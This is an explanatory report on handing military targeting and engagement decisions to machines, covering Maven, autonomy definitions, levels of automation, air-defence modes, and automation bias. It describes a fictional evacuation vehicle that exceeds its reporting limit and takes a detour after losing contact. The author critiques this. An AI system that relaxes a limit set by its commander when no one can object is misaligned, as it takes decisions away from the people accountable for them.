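# Shifting Decisions from Human Operators to Machines in Defence: Accountability and Experimentation

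## What is handed over when a machine takes on a military decision

Armed forces have used machines for parts of an attack since at least the Second World War, when bombsights calculated when to release a bomb. In the past decade, they have also begun using software to pick objects out of drone video, propose them as targets and recommend which aircraft should strike them. A few weapons can now search for and attack a target that no person chose. Delegation here means letting a machine carry out a step or make a choice that a person used to handle.

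The practice has grown quickly. US forces used a program called the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments, officers and campaigners disagree about how much of the decision the machine takes on in such cases and who is accountable for the result.

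### The steps of a strike

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, during the US invasion of Iraq, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 commanders diverted a B-1 bomber there, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) uses the strike to introduce what soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes what people do at each of these steps when an unplanned target appears. In that publication, "fix" covers identifying and locating a target. "Target" covers choosing how to attack and getting permission, so the table below splits that step in two. The table's right-hand column draws on CSIS, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), and the weapon functions in the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy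 in Weapon Systems* (2023).

| Step | What people do | What a machine may do now |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Commanders set priorities and direct the sensors; analysts watch the feeds. | Computer vision scans live drone and satellite video and draws a box around possible targets. |
| Identify | Analysts establish whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type it is and exactly where it is. | Software combines radar, imagery and intercepted signals and labels the object; an analyst checks the label. |
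| Track | Sensor crews keep the object in view and go back a step if they lose it. | Sensors and weapons follow the object automatically. |
| Choose | Staff decide what effect they want, match a weapon and an aircraft to it, and estimate the collateral damage. | Software ranks targets by importance and ranks the available aircraft by time, distance and fuel. |
| Approve | Staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list; the officer with authority approves. | Software assists the officers who approve. An autonomous weapon, once activated, needs no approval for the particular target. |
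| Engage | The crew receives the order and releases the weapon once someone has confirmed that the target is hostile. | The weapon times its own shot or steers itself to the target. |
| Assess | Analysts study new imagery and may recommend a second attack. | Software reviews damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes. |

The right-hand column lists what the equipment can do, not how well it does it. CSIS relied in part on unpublished documents from Palantir, the company that builds Maven, and both Palantir and the Pentagon declined to discuss the program's performance in Iran, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Public information is most limited on approval. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), relying on a 2024 Pentagon release, mentions only that Maven assists the chain of command in approving strikes.

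In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that had handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had drawn on more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, so the comparison probably overstates the software's benefit, but the saving would still be large if the true reduction were well below a hundredfold. Much of the saving comes from the dull work of assembling data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, said that before such software his people spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

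### Task, authority, responsibility, accountability

People who speak of "shifting responsibility to machines" may mean any of four things. A task is a piece of work, such as finding a tank in a video or calculating where a bomb will fall. Decision authority is the recognised power to make a given choice in a given situation, such as approving that tank as a target. A person or body has responsibility for a decision when it and its results can rightly be attributed to them. Accountability means having to explain the decision, and bear its consequences, before a superior, a court or the public. Military doctrine also distinguishes authority, responsibility and accountability. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), for example, gives each its own heading in its account of what a commander has.

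Even in ordinary flying, pilots already remain responsible for tasks that a machine performs. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a US aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the pilot is still responsible despite not being in direct control.

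Commanders routinely delegate authority to other people. Under US Air Force doctrine, the commander of a joint force may give the power to approve an urgent strike to the air commander, who may pass it on to the officer running that day's operations. For targets that planners have approved in advance, the aircrew normally holds this power. Senior officers remain accountable after each handover, since they are also responsible for delegating properly.

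A machine can take over a task. In practice it can also take over authority, because a force that switches on a weapon able to pick its own targets has given that choice to the weapon. Responsibility and accountability are harder to transfer, because no court can punish a program. In 2019 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Article 36 (2019), a group that campaigns on weapons policy, reprinted the text with a commentary. The principle does not establish that any particular person could fairly take the blame, however, and the report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) records that governments disagreed over whether autonomy could leave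 an "accountability gap". The rest of the debate depends on whether responsibility can be transferred at all once the task and the authority have been.

### Degrees of autonomy, and the loop

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Three other definitions follow from this one, and in a June 2026 memorandum the president told the Pentagon to review them.

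A semi-autonomous weapon system is one whose users intend it, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The machine may still detect and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and steer to impact. Missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that the seeker will detect only the chosen target.

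An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department calls some of these weapons operator-supervised. They do not need a person's consent to engage a target, but a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.

Whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the words "specific target group". A drone that an officer sends against a column of enemy tanks visible on a screen is semi-autonomous, because a particular formation is a specific target group. The same drone is autonomous if it is sent to destroy any tank of a particular model in a valley, because a model of tank is not such a group. The distinction is less clear in use. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article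 in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes a swarm that a brigade launches against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the definitions do not settle whether the drones may now hunt them one by one based on the original selection.

How a weapon is classified also depends on how a force chooses to operate it. The US manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as supervised by an operator. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on each target. If so, users operate the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could work as an autonomous one.

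Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the machine acts only after a person approves each action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match with semi-autonomous weapons is loose because an operator can select a column of tanks once, and a swarm may then attack a dozen vehicles in it without further approval.

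The distinction now matters in practice. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, unpublished but seen by Bloomberg News, which anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, also quotes a Pentagon official who insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

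### When the person decides and the software has chosen

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it is software that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. The US directive applies only to weapons, so on a plain reading Maven falls outside all the categories above, however much of the kill chain it handles.

Such software can settle most of a decision before a person approves it. Suppose an officer has to approve a strike on a missile battery, using software with the functions that CSIS and Klare describe. Computer vision has found the battery in a satellite feed and labelled it. The program has placed it on a list of missile batteries and ranked the list by strategic importance. It has also ranked the aircraft that could reach the battery and drawn up a course of action that includes the direction of attack and the munition. The officer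 sees the battery near the top of the list, with a recommended aircraft beside it, and clicks to approve the strike.

Formally the choice belongs to the officer alone. But the officer never saw the objects that the vision model passed over, did not set the measure of importance, and may have little except the program's own picture to check the program against. Refusing the target remains possible, though the grounds for refusing it would often have to come from somewhere other than the screen. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the general pattern: people keep the authority to decide, while the ranking, framing and narrowing of information constrains their independent judgment. (They also read the US directive as mandating human involvement in every engagement, which is hard to square with its definition of an autonomous weapon.)

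The pace of work adds to the effect. According to a CSIS count cited by Al-Monitor, US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day three weeks into the Iran war, an average of one every three to five minutes. Officers work in parallel, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before, so this average does not measure how long anyone had to think about a given strike.

### From bombsights to drones

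Kahn traces these systems back through a series of bombing aids, with the person giving the machine a more general instruction at each stage. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War helped a bombardier calculate the release point. With the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, an operator marked the target with a beam and the bomb followed it. Kits from the late 1990s added satellite and inertial guidance to ordinary bombs, so the operator only had to enter coordinates. With the target-recognition software now in development, the operator defines a set of targets and a "kill box", an area within which the weapon may attack.

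Air and missile defence moved to autonomy more directly, because incoming weapons may leave a crew no time to approve each shot. The US directive allows operator-supervised weapons to select and engage objects, but not people, without the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need, if they are protecting bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack.

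Attack weapons with similar freedom are older than one might assume from the current debate. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, could detect an enemy radar by its emissions and destroy it, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's present definition. Radars are unusually easy for a machine to recognise because they transmit.

Radio jamming explains much of what has happened since. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that crashes into its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, although operators flew it by hand until the final dive. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and continue if the signal failed. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly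 perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, but such claims are hard to confirm. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection. Some analysts then called the weapon fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

### Why armed forces delegate, and what worries their critics

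Officers want machines to speed up decisions. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools let leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and the revised targeting doctrine says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Jamming is another reason for autonomy, since a drone that depends on a radio link fails when the enemy cuts it.

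Another reason to automate is scale, because a force that needs one pilot for every drone soon runs out of pilots. Anduril advertises teams of cheap drones under a single operator. When the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he spoke of low-cost, high-precision weapons and of needing "both quality and quantity", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026); its planners want it working by October 2027. Remote strikes also keep aircrews out of danger.

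Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against fully autonomous weapons, objects to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines on moral, legal, accountability and security grounds. With decision-support software, the fear is that human approval becomes a formality. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, in newspaper remarks quoted by Klare, said people may end up "just relying on what the machine is telling them". Critics have raised this concern since the bombing that killed more than 170 people at a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the bombing, and US officials have pointed to human error and out-of-date maps.

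Another worry is that weapons that select their own targets may act unexpectedly. According to a working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, every autonomous weapon will be unpredictable to some degree, because its behaviour depends on surroundings that its designers cannot fully foresee. Limiting its task, area and time of operation might somewhat reduce the problem.

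## How authority is divided between people and machines

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a job go to a person and which to a machine. The subject began with air traffic control. In 1951 ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised a US government board on what people should do in future control towers and cockpits. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), compared what people did better than the machines of the day with what the machines did better.

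### Fitts's list

The psychologists judged that people were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgment. They judged that machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who took the list literally would automate everything in the second group and leave the first to people.

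Military writers still divide tasks according to what people and machines each do well. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide for British and American policymakers, assigns people the tasks that depend on context and creative exploration, and machines the ones that need speed, precision, repetition or very large volumes of data. It advises armed forces to hand machines as many tasks as possible and to move people to tasks at the limit of what the machines can do.

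The set of tasks that people do better than machines keeps changing. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues included perceiving patterns in that set, but it is now the first thing Maven's computer vision does. They had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and by 1962 Fitts had called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He argued that if psychologists understood exactly how a person does a task, engineers could in principle build a machine to do it at least as well, so the list of human strengths mostly reflected what psychologists did not yet know.

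de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it all the same. It is simple, it gives a definite answer where most rival methods give only factors to consider, and it matches how designers have in fact automated aircraft and cars. But they defend it as a theory that explains divisions of work people have already made, and they say it was never meant as a guide to engineering decisions.

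For weapons, the list has another gap, because it compares performance but does not cover authority. If software recognises tanks more reliably than an analyst, that is a good reason to let it label them. But the decision to destroy a particular tank depends on what is next to it, what the commander wants to achieve and who will be accountable for the result, and more reliable recognition does not settle these questions.

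### Ten levels, and then four functions

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated submarine vehicles, proposed a scale of ten ways to share a decision between a person and a computer. The table gives a condensed version of the scale. The examples in its right-hand column are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon.

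| Level | What the computer does | Applied to an incoming missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help. | The crew works out by itself which launcher to use. |
| 2 | Offers all the options. | It lists every launcher that could reach the missile. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few. | It shows the two best launchers. |
| 4 | Recommends one option. | It recommends one launcher. |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves. | It fires when the operator presses a button. |
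| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts. | It fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects. |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person. | It fires and reports the launch. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked. | It fires and keeps a log. |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it calculates that it should. | It fires and reports only launches that meet a preset test. |
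| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person. | It fires, and the crew has no part in the matter. |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the use of force, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If an operator does not respond because they are distracted, overloaded or unsure, the launch goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. "Human in the loop" corresponds to level 5, and "human on the loop" to level 6, or to level 7 if the operator can still abort after launch. The AI-initiated systems anticipated in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine would belong at level 6 or above.

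Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels of automation. The scale describes a whole system with one number and assumes that the person loses whatever control the computer gains. Maven does not fit well on the scale because it finds and labels objects with little human help but does not fire weapons.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer sets the level of automation for each function separately. On this model, Maven is highly automated in gathering and analysis, perhaps at level 3 or 4 in deciding, and low in acting. A missile battery whose operator must approve each launch is also highly automated in gathering and analysis, but it is at level 5 in deciding and acts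 almost fully automatically once the operator has pressed the button. The radar-hunting Harpy is highly automated in all four functions after launch.

Designers using the model also judge a proposed setting first by its effects on the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, temptation to stop checking, and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision. In Maven's case, they would closely examine the second function, where the software ranks the targets.

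### The job that is left over

All three methods can lead a designer to treat work as a fixed quantity, so that the person no longer has to do whatever the machine takes on. Critics call this the substitution myth. Parasuraman and his co-authors rejected it too, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Sidney Dekker and David Woods, sharp critics of Fitts's list, wanted designers to work on how people and machines coordinate instead of asking who does what.

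An analyst who used to search drone video for vehicles may now check the boxes that software draws around possible ones. This creates new work. The analyst has to know which vehicles the software tends to miss, notice when it fails in fog or after the enemy changes its camouflage, and stay practised at searching even though the daily work no longer requires it. Comparing the old tasks would not have revealed these new ones, because they did not exist before the software arrived.

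When a machine takes over a task, the operator's new job is often to monitor it. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Three decades earlier, Fitts and colleagues wrote that monitoring is one of the worst arrangements for keeping a person alert, and that nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the situation beforehand. They therefore proposed that machines should, as a rule, monitor people, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace. A weapon that will not fire into a no-strike area, even if the operator orders it to, follows the same principle.

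The levels are not much better than the list at describing real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with a fellow researcher that such models may not describe how people behave in complex systems. De Winter and Dodou reply that the critics' alternative, cooperation between people and machines, gives engineers no explicit answer about whether to automate a function. They have a point, since somebody must still decide whether a person has to press the launch button. The models are useful for laying out the available settings, but they are a poor guide to how a tired crew will work under a given one.

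### A division built into an air-defence battery

Air defence forces have used these settings the longest. A Patriot battery, part of the US Army's main long-range air-defence system, has two engagement modes. In the semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and ranks threats, and an operator must order each launch. In the automatic mode, the computer launches at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator intervenes. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic moves the launch decision from level 5 to level 6 or 7, while the radar, missiles and crew stay the same. So the officer who orders the switch makes a bigger decision about delegation than an operator who later approves or stops one shot.

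People set rules beforehand that determine what the machine may shoot at. Crews of the US Navy's Aegis ships write "doctrine statements", which are conditional rules based on factors such as a contact's speed, height, heading and distance. If a contact meets the conditions, the system identifies it as a threat or engages it, depending on the rule. Such rules are exact and fast, but they can fail in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. In 2003, for example, a Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down.

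The rules must also cover unidentified aircraft, for which NATO forces use three weapons control states. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" restricts it to targets it has identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" forbids firing except in self-defence or on a formal order. An unidentified aircraft is therefore a permitted target only under "weapons free", unless it attacks. When software applies these states, a commander who announces "weapons free" in a crowded sky accepts that the software may fire on friendly aircraft it fails to identify.

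Operating limits restrict a weapon to a set area, period, types of target and conditions. A battery might engage automatically only within ten kilometres of an airfield, for the next 20 minutes, against objects falling faster than any aircraft can dive. The speed condition greatly reduces the risk of hitting friendly objects, because few of them behave like a ballistic missile. Small attack drones are harder to separate this way because they look much like small friendly drones.

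A time limit needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. Permission to engage can lapse, so that the weapon returns to waiting for approval. If the operator instead has a fixed time to answer a single request, the designer has to choose whether silence means yes or no. A weapon that holds fire when it gets no answer can let an attack through, but one that fires can kill someone whom the operator was still trying to identify. An operator who needs ten seconds to examine a contact and has only five in which to object has no real veto. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a system to finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and otherwise to stop or obtain further input.

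The same choice arises on a larger scale when communications are lost. A drone that loses its link can fly home, circle and wait, continue against a target that someone has already selected, or look for new ones. If semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft lose their link, the directive forbids them to select targets that no operator has chosen. US air-defence doctrine takes nearly the opposite approach to crewed units. A unit that has lost all contact with higher headquarters goes into "autonomous operation", in which its commander assumes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets.

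Operators also have to know which of these settings is in force. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US civil aviation authority's design standard, calls for automated systems to keep users informed of the operating mode, the system's intent and any failure or loss of performance. It does not cover weapons, but operators need this information even more in a battery where the same screen may mean that the system is waiting for them in one mode and about to fire in the other.

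### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

Preset rules cover only the cases that someone foresaw, and close supervision fails when an enemy jams the communications link. Some researchers have therefore turned to mission command, which officers use to direct people they cannot watch. The commander sets out the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out the method. The practice began in the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy.

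In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing meaningful human control, the contested standard that people keep enough understanding of and influence over the use of force to answer for it. They argue that this standard ties a person to constant oversight, which slows the machine down and gives an enemy a radio link to attack. Under meaningful human command, a commander would delegate execution to a capable machine within limits that testers have certified in advance, and the machine could pass parts of the job on to other machines.

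A fictional evacuation illustrates how authority can be divided between a commander and a machine. Enemy fire has badly wounded a soldier, and aircraft cannot land, so the commander entrusts the casualty to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle presents three routes with their risks. The commander picks one, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. On the way, dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

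Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, the quality that officers prize in a good subordinate. But the order required the vehicle to report a long detour without specifying what to do if nobody answered. A sergeant might well have asked about that before setting off, whereas the vehicle only read back its route and constraints. It then relaxed a limit when no one could object, and the story ends with a stable patient and a satisfied commander. The same reasoning looks less acceptable in an armed drone that must ask before it attacks outside its zone, loses contact, and calculates that its commander would have wanted the attack.

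Writing for the Association of the United States Army in 2020, Robert Bunker judged that machines could accept risk, could not take part in mutual trust, and could only partly meet four other principles of mission command: shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues raise all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, but they rely heavily on the imagined evacuation to do so. They also acknowledge in the same chapter that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding, so the new ratings are best read as a programme of research.

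A related proposal would build the commander's intent into the software. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University make it in *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense. They argue that approving the final strike comes too late, because algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets by then. They would translate intent, policy and rules of engagement into constraints and numerical weights that affect every automated choice. Slow-changing elements, such as the mission's purpose, would stay fixed, and the weights would strengthen or dampen the machine's quick reactions to local events.

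Annett and Giordano's view seems to have shifted. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they wrote that designating and engaging targets would require immediate human evaluation and approval. The 2026 article's diagnosis is persuasive for software like Maven, but its remedy moves judgment to whoever sets the weights, perhaps weeks earlier and without sight of the target. The article also gives no example of a real order turned into numbers. A force could use both safeguards, setting the weights in advance and requiring a person's approval at the end.

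### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Officers can delegate to people because subordinates have abilities that do not appear in the order, such as understanding its purpose. A lieutenant told to stop vehicles crossing a bridge will see that the colonel did not have a bus full of refugees in mind, even though the order did not mention buses. A machine has only the description of the purpose that its designers and commander managed to encode, but mission command is supposed to be most useful in cases that nobody described.

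Machines can raise some questions about an order. The evacuation vehicle compares routes, shows the drawbacks of each and prompts the commander to specify how much risk is acceptable. Software can also flag two instructions that conflict or a target it cannot classify with confidence. It will miss a conflict it cannot represent, such as a lawful order that has become pointless because the war aim changed that morning.

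Refusal is harder to reproduce in a machine. Soldiers in many armed forces have a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. A weapon can be programmed not to fire outside its zone or at coordinates on a no-strike list, and it may follow these limits more dependably than a frightened or vengeful soldier, which is a serious argument for building such locks. But a lock is an earlier order from a designer or a senior officer that overrides a later one. It prevents only the wrongs that they anticipated, and the armed force can remove it by changing the software.

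No one can punish a machine. A force can withdraw, repair or retrain it, but that prospect does not influence its behaviour beforehand as the prospect of a court martial influences a soldier's. When a colonel delegates a decision to a captain, both must answer for what happens, but when the decision is delegated to a machine, responsibility stays entirely with the people who designed, approved and activated it. In practice, thirty sergeants will also interpret a vague order in different ways, some of them correctly, while thirty vehicles running the same software may all make the same mistake at once.

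Hepworth and colleagues say that mutual trust does not apply to machines. They would give robots a rank only as a symbol of what each is fit to do, and they leave command with a human. On this account, the machine is not a subordinate in the sense that makes mission command safe, and the intent it receives works as a richer set of operating limits. The discipline of writing a good order still carries over well to machines. Such an order states a purpose, sets firm limits, and specifies when to report back and what to do if no reply comes. The order in the evacuation story lacked that last instruction.

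### An illustration: thirty drones and one operator

Suppose that 30 attack drones fly side by side towards a base at 50 metres per second. The defenders identify them at 5 kilometres, which leaves 100 seconds. One operator must approve each engagement, which takes ten seconds per drone. The operator can approve only ten engagements in that time, so the other 20 drones reach the base without anyone having decided whether to engage them. This example uses invented figures and interceptors that never run out, never miss and arrive instantly.

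The number of drones cleared equals the number of operators times the identification distance, divided by the product of the drones' speed and the seconds per approval. Clearing all 30 therefore requires 15 kilometres of warning with one operator, 5 kilometres with three, or an approval time of 3.3 seconds. The table compares four options.

| Arrangement | What happens in the time available | What it costs |
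|---|---|---|
| Three operators | Each clears ten drones, so people approve all 30 with no time to spare. | Two more trained people on every shift, and a way to stop two of them working on the same drone. |
| Approval of groups | Software sorts the drones into six groups of five. At 15 seconds a group, one operator finishes in 90 seconds. | Three seconds of attention per drone. A friendly drone that the software has put in the wrong group gets approved with the rest. |
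| Earlier detection | Identification at 15 kilometres gives one operator the 300 seconds needed. | More sensors, some of them farther forward and exposed to attack, and less certain identification at long range. |
| Delegation inside a fixed zone | The operator clears six drones before they come within 2 kilometres. The system engages the other 24 in the last 40 seconds. | No person judges those 24 one by one, and friendly aircraft must stay out of the zone while it is active. |

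With either three operators or earlier detection, a human can still decide on every drone at the original ten seconds each, but neither option leaves much room for delay. If an interceptor needs the last 20 seconds to reach its target, three operators can decide on only 24 drones, and a single operator needs the drones identified at 16 kilometres. If each decision takes 11 seconds, three operators can decide on only 27.

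When an operator approves contacts in groups instead of one at a time, the software that forms the groups makes part of the decision. Group approval suits a formation of drones that has flown together from enemy territory. But five contacts close together over a town may have nothing else in common, because police, journalists and the defenders' own troops also fly drones there.

Inside the zone, the system engages 24 drones in 40 seconds, which gives the operator less than two seconds for each. The operator has time to halt the whole engagement if something looks badly wrong, but not to spare a single drone. The operator could make better use of the first 60 seconds by looking for contacts that might be friendly and excluding them, instead of approving six that are obviously hostile. However, the system would then fire on any friendly drone the operator overlooked.

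The result also depends on how many drones the attacker sends at once. If the same 30 drones came in three waves of ten, 100 seconds apart, the single operator could approve every engagement. If 60 came together, individual approval would require six operators with 5 kilometres of warning or one operator with 30 kilometres, while the zone would need only more interceptors and a system that can fire them fast enough.

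## What human supervisors can and cannot do

The operator in the drone illustration had too little time to check any single target inside the zone. Anyone who watches a machine or approves its proposals faces a similar problem, because people can correct only the mistakes they notice. To notice them, supervisors need time, a source of information other than the machine, knowledge of how the machine tends to fail, and recent practice at the task. They must then be free to overrule the machine. Kahn warns that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, since adding a person does not by itself reduce the risk.

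### What it takes to correct a machine

Extra time helps only if the supervisor can use it to look at something new. An officer who has ten minutes to review a target, but only the software's output to review, will mostly reread the same conclusions. A second source helps as long as it does not share the first one's mistake. If an old map led the software to label a clinic as a barracks, a reviewer who consults the same map will agree with the label, but one who calls a unit near the building may learn that it is wrong.

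Supervisors also need to know what kind of mistake to expect. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, since nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look. An analyst who knows that the software misses vehicles under camouflage nets can search the tree lines, which would be harder to work out from knowing only that it is "95 per cent accurate".

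A common explanation of automation bias is that people save mental effort where they can. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, adds a motive it calls moral buffering. An officer who follows a machine's advice can share the guilt for a bad result with whoever decided to use the machine.

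Reliable machines can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After 500 correct labels, checking the next one feels like wasted effort, and the check usually finds no error.

People who supervise a machine that does a task well have few chances to practise the task themselves. Skills also fade when training covers only part of a job. According to a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot air defence batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".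 Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues fear a similar loss of ethical judgment, or "moral deskilling", among people who repeatedly leave hard choices to software. The fear is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

A supervisor who has all of this may still find it hard to refuse a recommendation. If an officer rejects a recommended target that turns out to be a missile launcher, and the launcher fires an hour later, the officer has to explain that decision alone. Standing orders can also take the choice away. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Any resulting error then comes from the senior officers who approved the procedures, not from the operator's bias.

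People can also rely on a machine too little. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment despite evidence that the machine does better. The US Navy guards against this by having F/A-18 pilots leave catapult launches to the flight computer. Supervisors therefore have to judge case by case whether to trust the machine, and two military accidents show that trusting it too much or too little can kill.

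### Two aircraft that Patriot batteries took for missiles

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The Royal Air Force board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

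The board attributed the false label partly to the criteria in the Patriot's computer. These were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A friendly aircraft can normally identify itself by answering an electronic challenge through a system called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the aircrew received no cockpit warning of it. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

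The Patriot crew had little chance of catching the mistake in the minute available. According to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. The crew also had little independent information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Their training had covered generic threats without focusing on how to recognise false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

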